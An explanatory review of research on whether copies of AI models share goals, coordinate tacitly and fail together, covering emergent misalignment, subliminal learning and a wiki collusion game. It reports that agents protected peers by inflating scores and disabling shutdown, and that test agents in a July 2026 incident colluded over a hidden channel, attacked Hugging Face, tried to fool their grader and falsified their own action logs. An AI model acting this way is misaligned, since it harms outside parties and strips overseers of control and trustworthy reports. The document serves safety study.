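### One goal, conflicting interests

Two copies can have the same goal and still want different outcomes if the goal is *indexical*, meaning that it refers to whoever has it, usually through a word such as "my". Wanting "my task" to succeed is indexical, but wanting a certain river to be clean is not.

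Suppose two hospitals use copies of one model to buy medicine, and the supplier has only 100 doses left. Hospital A needs 80 and hospital B needs 60. If each copy's goal is to supply its own hospital, their goals conflict, because no division of the doses meets both needs. If both copies have the goal of getting as many patients treated as possible across the two hospitals, their goals do not conflict, and any division that gives A between 40 and 80 doses treats 100 patients.

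The difference is easy to see in symbols. Let u(x) be the value that a copy places on an outcome x. With the indexical goal,

u_A(x) = f(x, A) and u_B(x) = f(x, B)

The function f is the same for both copies, but it gives different values because each copy puts its own hospital into it. With a goal about the state of the world,

u_A(x) = u_B(x) = g(x)

We can't infer which kind of goal two copies have from the fact that their parameters are identical. The parameters determine how a model responds to its context, and the context determines which hospital "my hospital" is. If the model learned to serve whoever gives it instructions, its copies will often be on opposite sides of a negotiation. If it learned to bring about one particular state of the world, its copies share an aim, but they may still disagree about how to achieve it, for example because only one of them has read that hospital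 A's patients are sicker.

The word "me" is also ambiguous for an AI. It could mean the instance in a single conversation, all copies of the model, or the character the model has learned to play. A goal of keeping "me" running could bring copies into conflict if "me" means the instance, but give them a shared aim if it means the model.

Shah used indexical goals, which refer to whoever holds them, to challenge Hubinger's claim that very similar AIs would find it easy to cooperate. Hubinger agreed that AIs aligned with different people would inherit some of those people's conflicts, but expected bargaining between such AIs to be much less dangerous than bargaining between people and a misaligned AI. If Hubinger is right, copies of a well-aligned assistant may have more conflicting interests than copies of a misaligned one, because each aligned copy is trying to help a different person.

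### Narrow training with broad effects

To test whether fine-tuning does more than direct a model to a task, researchers have trained models on something narrow and then asked them about other subjects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as recommending violence to make quick money. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*. Nadaf (2026) writes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that 20% of the answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, as were 6% of the answers to a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course.

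*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect in GPT-4o after training it on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Good advice on the same subjects did not cause it. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned.

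These results support Shah. Two companies could start from the same parameters and, after a few thousand training examples, one could have an aligned model and the other a misaligned one. Hubinger's view fits the harmless cases, where learning to give good legal advice changes a model's job and little else, but not the harmful ones, where narrow training changed how the model behaved almost everywhere.

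Models also react very differently to the same training. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on each of thirteen datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They then tested for eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery, leaving out questions on the training data's subject. Their scale runs from 0, where fine-tuning changed nothing, to 1, where the model misbehaved as often as possible.

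| Model | Average change over thirteen datasets |
|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 |

The most extreme scores may be misleading. Ministral also became less capable, so part of its score may reflect mistakes. The unusual design of Qwen3.8-27B may have kept the fine-tuning from reaching much of the network. But even the scores of Llama and Gemma-4 differ almost fourfold. A competitor that copies a training method but starts from a different model may therefore get a differently aligned result.

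Models that seem equally misaligned can also misbehave in different ways. Among the 104 fine-tuned models, Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs with identical scores on the eight questions that most studies use. In 68% of these pairs, the models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of misbehaviour, most often deception.

Evidence from inside the models supports Hubinger's view more strongly. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", was active in every emergently misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better.

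Nadaf found such a pattern in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model the same responses twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once with one describing the speaker as careful, and recorded how its internal activity differed. Doing this for four unrelated subjects produced four patterns with an average overlap of 0.51, compared with about 0.0008 expected for random patterns.

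Blocking this pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to the original model raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. But blocking it also kept the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so it isn't a practical remedy.

Different models seem to become misaligned in similar ways. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that harmful fine-tuning strengthened the same kinds of features in every model studied, those for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play. The fine-tuning weakened features for refusal and empathetic language. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning helps predict how well aligned its answer will be afterwards.

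This partly answers Shah's question about why misaligned goals should match. Language models may have only a few easy ways to become misaligned, and several of them involve playing a character the model already knows. But a nasty character is not the kind of goal Hubinger had in mind. These models mostly give bad answers, and the experiments don't show that they are pursuing any particular goal, let alone the same one.

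It is also unclear how stable the effect is. Wang and colleagues removed the misalignment caused by insecure code by training the model on just 200 harmless examples. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found that both the damage and the recovery depended heavily on superficial features of the data. Rapid recovery largely disappeared once they controlled for response length. If such small differences in data can change a model's alignment, variants fine-tuned by different companies are less likely to stay alike.

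### Traits that spread through unrelated data

A model can also pick up a trait from another model's outputs even when the outputs seem unrelated to the trait, which is called *subliminal learning*. In the original 2025 experiment, Cloud and colleagues instructed a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, such as cats, and then had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and used them to fine-tune a "student" model that never saw the instruction. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often named the same one.

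Worse traits can spread in the same way. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (*Beyond Owls*, 2026) used a chess test that a model could win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the positions of the pieces. They altered a teacher model's internal activity so that it tried to cheat in every game, then had it write 100,000 number sequences. Students that learned from the teacher's probabilities for these numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students that learned from teachers without the cheating alteration did so in at most 7.3% of games.

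Cloud and colleagues argue that training a student to imitate any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's, if both started from the same values. The parameters that produce the numbers also affect the model's other behaviour, so the student becomes more like the teacher in general.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much a common starting point matters. They used 160-million-parameter versions of Pythia that differed in their random starting values, the order of their training data, or both. They counted a transfer when a student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any student in a comparison group trained on ordinary numbers did.

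| What teacher and student have in common | Runs with a transfer | Median rise in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting values only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Transfer is therefore possible without a common starting point, but much stronger with one. Larger models from different companies show a similar gap. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model told to love cats wrote a million number sequences. After training on these sequences, another copy of the Qwen model named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a Llama model did so in only a few percent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction.

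This supports Hubinger's claim that AIs will stay alike as developers improve them, at least within one family of models. A developer that trains a new version on an older version's outputs could pass on a misaligned trait that no filter would catch. A competitor that trains on the same outputs would run less risk if its model started from different parameters.

But the experiments also show that copies can differ, because each experiment begins by giving one copy a trait that the others don't have. A student may also show the trait only in certain contexts. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained a Qwen student on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, with Qwen's standard instructions at the top of every example. The student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with those instructions and 12.9% without them, which is not far above the original model's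 8.9%.

Nief and colleagues also found that the effect disappears with full fine-tuning, where developers adjust all of a model's parameters instead of training a small LoRA add-on. Tang and colleagues did find the effect with full fine-tuning, but only in a very small model, so it is hard to say how often traits spread this way in commercial training.

### Whether models favour their own copies

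If copies had common interests, they might favour one another. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, looked for such favouritism by asking models to match the names of AI models with pleasant and unpleasant words. On the ChatGPT website, GPT-4o favoured GPT over Gemini in 98.4% of its choices. Through the API, without an instruction identifying which model it was, it did so in 52.7%, close to chance.

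The researchers then told GPT-4o that it was either ChatGPT or Gemini. It favoured GPT 94.3% of the time when told it was ChatGPT and 0.2% of the time when told it was Gemini. Most of the other comparisons also reversed, though in one, Gemini's preference for itself only fell to about even. The assigned identity also affected how models rated job candidates and AI products.

So one sentence in the prompt can make copies of a model take opposite sides, which supports Shah's view that identical parameters don't guarantee common goals. But a company usually gives all the copies in its own chatbot the same name, so those copies would tend to have the same favourite.

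Models sometimes protect other AIs without being asked. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Potter and colleagues gave eight models tasks that could lead to the shutdown of another AI agent. All eight sometimes protected it, for example by inflating its test scores, disabling the shutdown mechanism or copying its parameters to another server. They did so more often, up to 99% of the time, when the other agent had been cooperative.

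A follow-up, *Peer Preservation in LLMs: A Replication and Deep Dive* (2026), replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad score. The four models tested protected the human about as much as the AI, which suggests that they weren't acting out of solidarity with other AIs. They may have been reluctant to harm a colleague. The replication didn't compare a model's own copies with other companies' models, so it can't show whether models favor their own copies.

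Models also show signs of favouritism in ordinary work. *The Quiet Bundling*, a post about research on coding agents, reports that agents tend to choose their own company's models when they write software that uses AI. When the software needs a model to judge the results, they mostly choose themselves. They may just have the most information about their own company's products. Whatever the reason, this habit would put more copies of the same few models into use.

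### How far alignment training carries

Alignment training can cover only some of the situations that a model's copies will meet. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic used older Claude models to study how well the training carries over to other situations. When they taught a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour fell to almost zero on a test that put it in fictional dilemmas. Models also behaved better after training on stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should act and why. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

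Where broad lessons carry over like this, copies doing very different jobs should be similarly aligned, as Hubinger expected. But Anthropic's Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A model could then be aligned in some situations and misaligned in others. Copies with the same parameters would tend to behave alike in the same situation, but at any given moment some would be behaving well and others badly because their situations differed.

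## Whether copies coordinate without being told to

Copies that share a goal still need a way to act on it together. During the Navier–Stokes work, OpenAI did the organising. Without such help, copies could either make matching choices without communicating, because they reason alike, or find a channel they can all use and plan there.

Researchers call matching without communication *tacit coordination*. The economist Thomas Schelling described in 1960 how people manage it. Two people who have to meet in Paris but can't contact each other might both go to the Eiffel Tower, because each expects the other to think of it. An option that stands out in this way is a *Schelling point*, or focal point. Copies of a model have an extra advantage, because whatever stands out to one will probably stand out to the rest. They may even match without considering each other.

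### When likeness helps and when it hurts

A simple measure of likeness is the *agreement rate*, the probability that two agents choosing independently give the same answer. If one agent gives answer i with probability pᵢ and the other gives it with probability qᵢ, then

agreement rate = Σ pᵢqᵢ

Suppose two copies must each name a city, and each independently says Paris with probability 0.8 and Tokyo with probability 0.2. They give the same answer with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68, so they win 68% of the time if the prize is for matching and 32% of the time if it is for differing. If one copy is replaced with a different model that says Paris with probability 0.2 and Tokyo with probability 0.8, the probability of a match falls to 0.32. The mixed pair is therefore worse at matching and better at differing.

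Copies can still differ if they choose at random. Two copies that each pick one of ten cities with equal probability will differ 90% of the time. Copies can also use a rule such as "the lower-numbered agent takes the first option", if each has a number. Copies that have neither randomness nor anything to tell them apart will always make the same choice.

Acting differently matters when several agents would otherwise crowd into one place or repeat each other's work. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from hiring. Two firms recruit from the same applicants, half of whom are highly productive. Each firm's AI can read either the CVs or the letters, which are equally informative but mislead in different cases. When both AIs read the same type of document, 69% of the people hired are highly productive, compared with 73% when one reads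 CVs and the other reads letters.

### Games between copies

Ballestero and colleagues asked 16 language models and 301 people to answer 12 open questions, such as naming a colour, a flower or a city. Some had only to give a valid answer, while others had to match another player's answer or differ from it. The table shows how often two people gave the same answer, and how often two copies of the same model did, averaged over the 16 models.

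| Task | Two people | Two copies |
|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% |
| Match the other player | 31% | 72% |
| Differ from the other player | 4% | 27% |

Copies with no reason to match still gave the same answer almost twice as often as people who were trying to match, so most of the copies' success at matching came from already being alike. But the models also changed their answers to suit the task. They gave "1" only 5.8% of the time when asked for any positive number, but 78.8% of the time when they had to match. Their written reasoning often covered which answer another player would find obvious.

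Trying to match didn't always help. Claude 4 Sonnet's copies agreed 89% of the time by default and 79% when they tried to match. Models also varied in how well their copies could give different answers. Copies of Gemma 3 27B gave the same answer about 92% of the time whatever the task, while DeepSeek-R1's agreement fell from 65% to 11% when its copies had to differ. Copies differed more often when they first listed many valid answers and then chose one at random.

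Telling the models that the other player was an identical copy, or a person, changed their reasoning but had little effect on the results, so copies don't seem to need to know they are copies to match. Pairs of different models agreed less than pairs of copies on all three tasks. They still gave the same answer 36% of the time by default, far more often than people did, perhaps because developers train their models on similar text.

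In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026), models answered multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They coordinated about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the obvious answer depended more on culture. Asking the models to choose the most culturally relevant option raised them to the human level or above. Groups of models from one family coordinated substantially better than mixed groups.

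Longer reasoning did not improve coordination. GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option on the list. This was a poor way to coordinate because the order of the list changed from player to player. Aharon and colleagues conclude that coordination depends more on what agents find obvious than on how long they think.

These questions reward only matching or only differing. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used games with more varied payoffs. They told each copy that the other players ran the same model, showed it the payoffs, and asked it to maximise its own reward in a single round. They compared the results with a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

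For example, suppose two players each choose A or B. If both choose A, Player 1 gets 3 points and Player 2 gets 2. If both choose B, Player 1 gets 2 and Player 2 gets 3. If they choose differently, neither gets anything. In the equilibrium where both randomise, each picks their preferred option 60% of the time. They often choose differently, so they average only 2.4 points in total. Two copies that both choose A get 5 points in total. The benchmark scores the equilibrium total as 0, the best possible total as 1 and the worst as −1, so these copies would score 1.

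Of the 13 models, the two strongest, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, beat the equilibrium in nearly every two-player game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four of the seven types of game, including the one where players have to make different choices. Several smaller open-weight models scored below −0.5 in that game, although they did well when players had to make the same choice. Copies may therefore struggle to make different choices because of a weakness in particular models, rather than because this is a lasting feature of copies.

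Coordination was much weaker in games between two teams of two or three agents. When each agent had three actions, nearly every model scored below the equilibrium in nearly every type of game. But Sinishaw and colleagues left the two strongest models out of the team games to save money. The other 11 had at most 14 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about teams of today's best models.

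Copies can score high without reasoning about each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, but both get more if both cooperate than if both defect. A copy might cooperate because it expects its twin to reach the same decision. However, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, found a simpler cause in some models. Copies of three models with 32 to 72 billion parameters cooperated in every round when they had to answer immediately. They no longer cooperated automatically when neutral labels replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect". Cooperation also collapsed when one of these models played against a smaller model that defected.

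### Sharing answers through a wiki

Naming the same flower is harmless, but *More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava and colleagues, 2026) tested whether copies would use the same ability to break a rule. In the game, several copies take the same four-question quiz at the same time. Each question asks what share of workers in a US state have construction jobs. The researchers made up the answers, so no model could know them from training.

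Each copy has private notes with two of the four quiz answers, so for any question, half the copies have the answer and half need it. The copies can't talk to each other, but they can all read and edit a wiki. The wiki has no search and no list of pages, so a copy can open a page only by typing its exact title. In each round, a copy can add text to one page, then read one page, then answer. The prompt forbids sharing answers with anyone or using anyone else's. It says that anyone taking the quiz can edit the wiki, but doesn't mention that the others are copies.

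To pass on an answer, one copy has to post it on a page and another has to guess the page's title, so the title is a Schelling point. Tan and colleagues count a *chance* each time a copy needs an answer, and a *use* each time it reads an answer that another copy posted and then gives that answer. The *collusion rate* is uses divided by chances. They tested five models in groups of up to 128 copies.

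| Copies in the group | Average of five models | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | 0% | 21% | 34% |
| 16 | 39% | 3% | 58% | 73% |
| 128 | 56% | 13% | 87% | 93% |

Larger groups collude more because a copy looking for an answer needs to find only one of the copies that posted it. Let π be the probability that a given holder has posted the answer under the title that the seeker tries. With h holders choosing independently, the probability that at least one has done so is

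1 − (1 − π)^h

If π is 0.2, this rises from 20% with one holder to 83% with eight. Real groups improve more slowly, because seekers try different titles. Suppose half the seekers try a popular title, for which π is 0.4, and the rest try titles that nobody else uses. The average is still 20% with one holder, but reaches only 49% with eight and can never exceed 50%.

Tan and colleagues predicted the behaviour of larger groups from that of pairs, using a fuller version of this formula that also allows for false answers that copies post as guesses. For groups of 4 to 16 copies, the predictions were typically within 2 percentage points of the measured rates. This suggests that copies in small groups mostly act independently and meet because they have the same habits.

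From 32 copies upwards, four of the five models colluded more than their behaviour in pairs would suggest. Part of the reason is that copies respond to what others have already written. Copies of Gemma 3 27B posted their answers more often after reading a wiki page full of other copies' notes. In a test of whether the page was the cause, pairs of copies were shown a page from a 64-copy game, and their rate of posting rose from 20% to 63%. Copies of Qwen3-8B sometimes gave up on the wiki after reading a page that contained only their own note. They did so in 23% of chances in pairs but only 1% in groups of 128, where copies were rarely alone on a page. Copies that end up on the same page without arranging it can thus create a channel, which then encourages more sharing.

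In tests of 14 models in groups of 16, removing the rule against sharing raised the collusion rate in eight models, lowered it in two and made no clear difference in four. Claude Opus 4.6 never colluded under the rule but did so in 55% of its opportunities without it, so its copies were able to coordinate but obeyed the instruction. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 hardly used the wiki with or without the rule. Gemma 3 27B colluded more with the rule than without it, possibly because it got the idea from the ban.

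Across the 14 models, the collusion rate did not rise with capability, as measured by scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. Under the rule, it fell as scores rose, though that trend depends on the four Claude models. Behaviour explains the differences better than ability. Qwen3-32B colluded far less than the smaller Qwen3-8B, mainly because its copies rarely posted an answer they held. They did so in 3% to 7% of rounds, compared with 86% to 90% for Qwen3-8B.

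These results come from a single quiz, and the researchers turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning or set it low wherever they could. They tested groups of more than 16 only with open models of up to 32 billion parameters. Stronger models are usually better at learning from examples in their context, so they might respond more to what other copies have written. Nobody has tested this in large groups.

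### Why mixed groups coordinated less

Tan and colleagues also put Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 27B in the same groups. The two models choose quite different titles for the same page. The table shows the share of first-round titles that each model chose, leaving out the name of the state. Capitalization matters because the wiki treats titles that differ only in capitals as different pages.

| Title after the state's name | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 3 27B |
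|---|---|---|
| construction occupation share | 51.3% | 0% |
| construction share | 12.3% | 0% |
| Construction Share | 11.6% | 23.6% |
| Construction Employment Share | 3.5% | 76.4% |
| Ten other titles | 21.4% | 0% |

The agreement-rate formula gives the probability that two copies choose the same title. For two Gemma copies it is 0.236² + 0.764², or 0.64. For two Qwen copies it is 0.30, most of which comes from their favourite title. A Qwen copy and a Gemma copy can meet only under the two titles that both models use, so their probability is

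0.116 × 0.236 + 0.035 × 0.764 = 0.054

In a group that is half Qwen and half Gemma, two copies picked at random are both Qwen a quarter of the time, both Gemma a quarter of the time, and one of each half the time. The probability that they choose the same title is therefore

0.25 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.054 = 0.26

The average for the two unmixed groups is (0.30 + 0.64)/2, or 0.47. Mixing cannot raise the probability above this average. For two models in shares x and 1 − x, the probability falls below the average by x(1 − x) times the sum of the squared differences between their title probabilities. Squares can't be negative, so the probability equals the average only if the two models choose titles in exactly the same proportions.

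Mixing different models reduced collusion only partly, because copies of the same model still coordinated with one another. In evenly mixed groups of 4, 8 and 16 copies, the collusion rate was 15, 11 and 6 percentage points below the average for unmixed groups of the same size. A mixed group of eight behaved much like two separate groups of four. In a group of four Qwen and four Gemma copies, the Qwen copies colluded in 39.8% of opportunities and the Gemma copies in 49.8%, compared with 36.9% and 52.0% in unmixed groups of four.

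If this pattern held in large groups, mixing two models would offer little protection. Halving a group from 128 copies to 64 lowers the collusion rate from 87% to 78% for Qwen3-8B and from 93% to 89% for Gemma 3 27B. An even mix of 128 copies would then have a collusion rate of roughly 84%, compared with an average of 90% for unmixed groups. Using more models helps more, because it splits the group into smaller parts. In tests on groups of 16 copies, which added a third model, Qwen3-4B, the collusion rate was 2 to 8 points below the unmixed average for mixes of two models and 9 to 16 points below it for mixes of all three.

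### Agents that found a channel

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing found a way to communicate and used it to organise an attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. This account follows their 2026 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

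OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of security tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a secret code. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but they all downloaded software from the same internal store, where they could see traces of one another's activity. Many agents with impossible tasks began to look for ways to cheat. On July 8, one of them realised that it could leave messages in the store and posted a request for help.

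Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 had taken part in the attack, which got deep into Hugging Face's systems.

The agents mainly wanted to fool the program that would grade them. They had soon worked out how to produce the secret codes without solving the tasks. OpenAI's grader didn't check how they had got the codes, so they could have had full marks by submitting them. But the agents believed, from reading the paper on ExploitGym, that the grader would check and disqualify them. Hundreds of them spent days trying to get around the check they expected, and they attacked Hugging Face largely in the hope of learning how the grader worked.

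A hierarchy formed within a day. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newer agent, which had the same task and a much larger computing budget. The newer agent divided the work among others and sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active. Some of those agents delegated parts of their work. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. The agents also developed conventions for claiming a job, asking others to wait and vetoing a plan.

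Some agents risked their own tasks for the group by running experiments that could crash them or make their tasks impossible to finish. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. Many volunteers believed they had already spoiled their own chances by seeing the code too early and so had little to lose. But one agent with a very large budget left agreed to end its run after others urged it to. The investigators noticed no agents that used others' work without contributing anything.

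The agents were often poorly organised. The main coordinator complained of duplicated effort. One agent announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Another asked everyone to wait, but someone overwrote its work anyway. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically. On July 12, many agents stopped running at once, including the leading coordinators of the attack, and activity fell sharply. By July 13, the group still had no general way to fool the grader. Even so, the investigators think the group reached several milestones that no single agent of similar ability would have reached alone.

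Some agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contain small, successful tests of this. The investigators had to rely on AI agents to read most of the material. Those readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues warn that their summaries may overstate how well the attacking agents worked together.

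In September 2026, Von Arx and colleagues reported another such board on DSEwiki, part of a public German wiki, where agents had made about 17,000 edits in May and June. According to Tan and colleagues, these agents were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it. The agents gave themselves names, exchanged messages and shared information that helped with their tasks. Nobody yet knows how so many of them settled on the same wiki. Von Arx and colleagues believe the case is unconnected to the attack on Hugging Face.

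### What the incident shows about copies

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one unreleased OpenAI research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. These shares depend partly on how many agents of each model OpenAI started, which Wijk and colleagues don't report, so they don't show that copies are especially willing to work together. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol joined too, so agents didn't need identical parameters to take part. But both models come from OpenAI and may have had similar training, so this is weak evidence of how a model from another company would have behaved.

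Some details suggest that the agents' similarity helped them coordinate. Agents often understood very terse messages from agents they didn't know at once, and the investigators suggest this may be partly because they were instances of the same or similar models. Two agents independently thought of personal mailboxes within about five hours of each other. But many agents were working on similar tasks with the same tools and the same crowded board, which could explain both observations.

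The agents also had a strong shared incentive. A general way to fool the grader would have helped every agent whose task was impossible, and one agent's success took nothing from another. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in learning about the grader, and 21 mentioned helping the others. Separately trained models in the same position would have had the same reason to cooperate. The incident doesn't show what copies do when their interests conflict, as they can when each copy's goal refers to its own user or task.

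Training may have mattered too. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, but examining this was outside the scope of the investigation. If that training carried over to the board, it could explain why agents accepted assignments from strangers, and a different model with similar training might have done the same.

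Finally, agents influenced one another. An agent that arrived on July 11 found hundreds of others already at work, and some newcomers joined a team almost immediately. Over 90% of the agents active on the board as the attack developed took part in it. Gemma's copies similarly posted more after reading a full page, but on a much smaller scale.

The clearest sign of uniform behaviour is that the investigators found no agent that tried to alert a human, though many recognised that the attack was outside their task and a few held back. If each of 1,200 agents had independently had a 1% chance of alerting someone, the chance that none would do so would have been less than one in 100,000. Either the chance was much lower for all of them, or they weren't acting independently. A shared model could explain that, but so could a shared belief that reporting wasn't part of the task, the lack of an obvious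 person to tell, or the example of the other agents.

The evidence can't separate the effects of shared parameters, a shared incentive, training to collaborate and the example of others, because all four may have acted together. Similarity probably matters most when agents have to find each other without help. In the wiki game, a Qwen copy and a Gemma copy rarely met because each had to guess the other's page title. If the wiki had listed its pages, either could have found the other's notes, much as the OpenAI agents found messages by browsing the software store.

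OpenAI or another laboratory could test these explanations by running a harmless version of the same situation and changing one factor at a time. One group could be copies of a single model, and another could mix models from several companies. A third could use a version of the model not trained to collaborate. Researchers could also change the scoring so that one agent gained only at another's expense. If copies still organised more readily than mixed groups when everything else was equal, that would be good evidence that shared parameters are the reason.

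## Whether copies and separately trained models fail together

AI systems can fail together without coordinating. If ten copies of a model check a contract and share a blind spot, they will all miss the same clause, and voting won't help. Replacing some of the copies with separately trained models helps only if those models make different mistakes.

### How many judges a group is worth

Suppose N judges estimate something, and their errors all have the same variance, σ². The *error correlation*, ρ, measures how closely two judges' errors move together. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. If every pair of judges has the same ρ, the error of their average has variance

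(σ²/N) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

With independent judges, the variance would be σ² divided by their number. A group of N correlated judges is therefore worth

N_eff = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

independent ones. As N grows, this effective number approaches 1/ρ but never reaches it. If ρ is 0.5, even a million judges are worth no more than two independent ones.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured ρ for four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model chose between a true and a false answer to questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. On average, the correlation between errors was 0.679 for two runs of the same model and 0.396 for two different models. The table applies the formula to these values.

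| Agents | Worth, if all are copies of one model | Worth, if all are different models |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 40 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| No limit | 1.5 | 2.5 |

In practice, people would probably run many copies of a few models. In a very large group with equal numbers of copies of m models, the average correlation is 0.396 + 0.283/m. With two models, the group is equivalent to about 1.9 independent forecasters, and with five, about 2.2.

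Begin and colleagues also had copies of Llama 3.1 8B trade in a simulated prediction market, where agents buy shares in the answer they predict and the price serves as the group's forecast. Markets of 5 to 40 copies were right 66.0% to 69.6% of the time, while a single copy was right 70.2% of the time. The differences are within the margin of error, so it is unclear whether the extra copies helped or hurt.

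Giving copies different instructions can provide some of the benefit of using different models. When Begin and colleagues gave ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy. Choosing tokens more randomly also lowered it, but at the highest setting the answers became clearly worse. These numbers come from small models and questions chosen to mislead, so the correlations may be lower on ordinary work.

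### How alike different companies' models are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied which wrong answers models choose in multiple-choice tests. They used data from two public leaderboards. Stanford's Helm had answers from 71 models to about 14,000 questions, and Hugging Face's had answers from 349 models to about 12,000.

When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would give 33%. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, two models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

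Two products can be almost identical without their users knowing. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related.

More recent work found high correlations in forecasting too. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The correlation between the models' errors (the forecast minus the outcome, with yes as 1 and no as 0) was 0.74 for Claude and Gemini, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude. By the formula, the three together are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference.

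Spiro compares these values with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. But forecasters' errors can be correlated even if the forecasters share no bias. If two people each give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, their errors are identical on every toss, even though neither has made a mistake.

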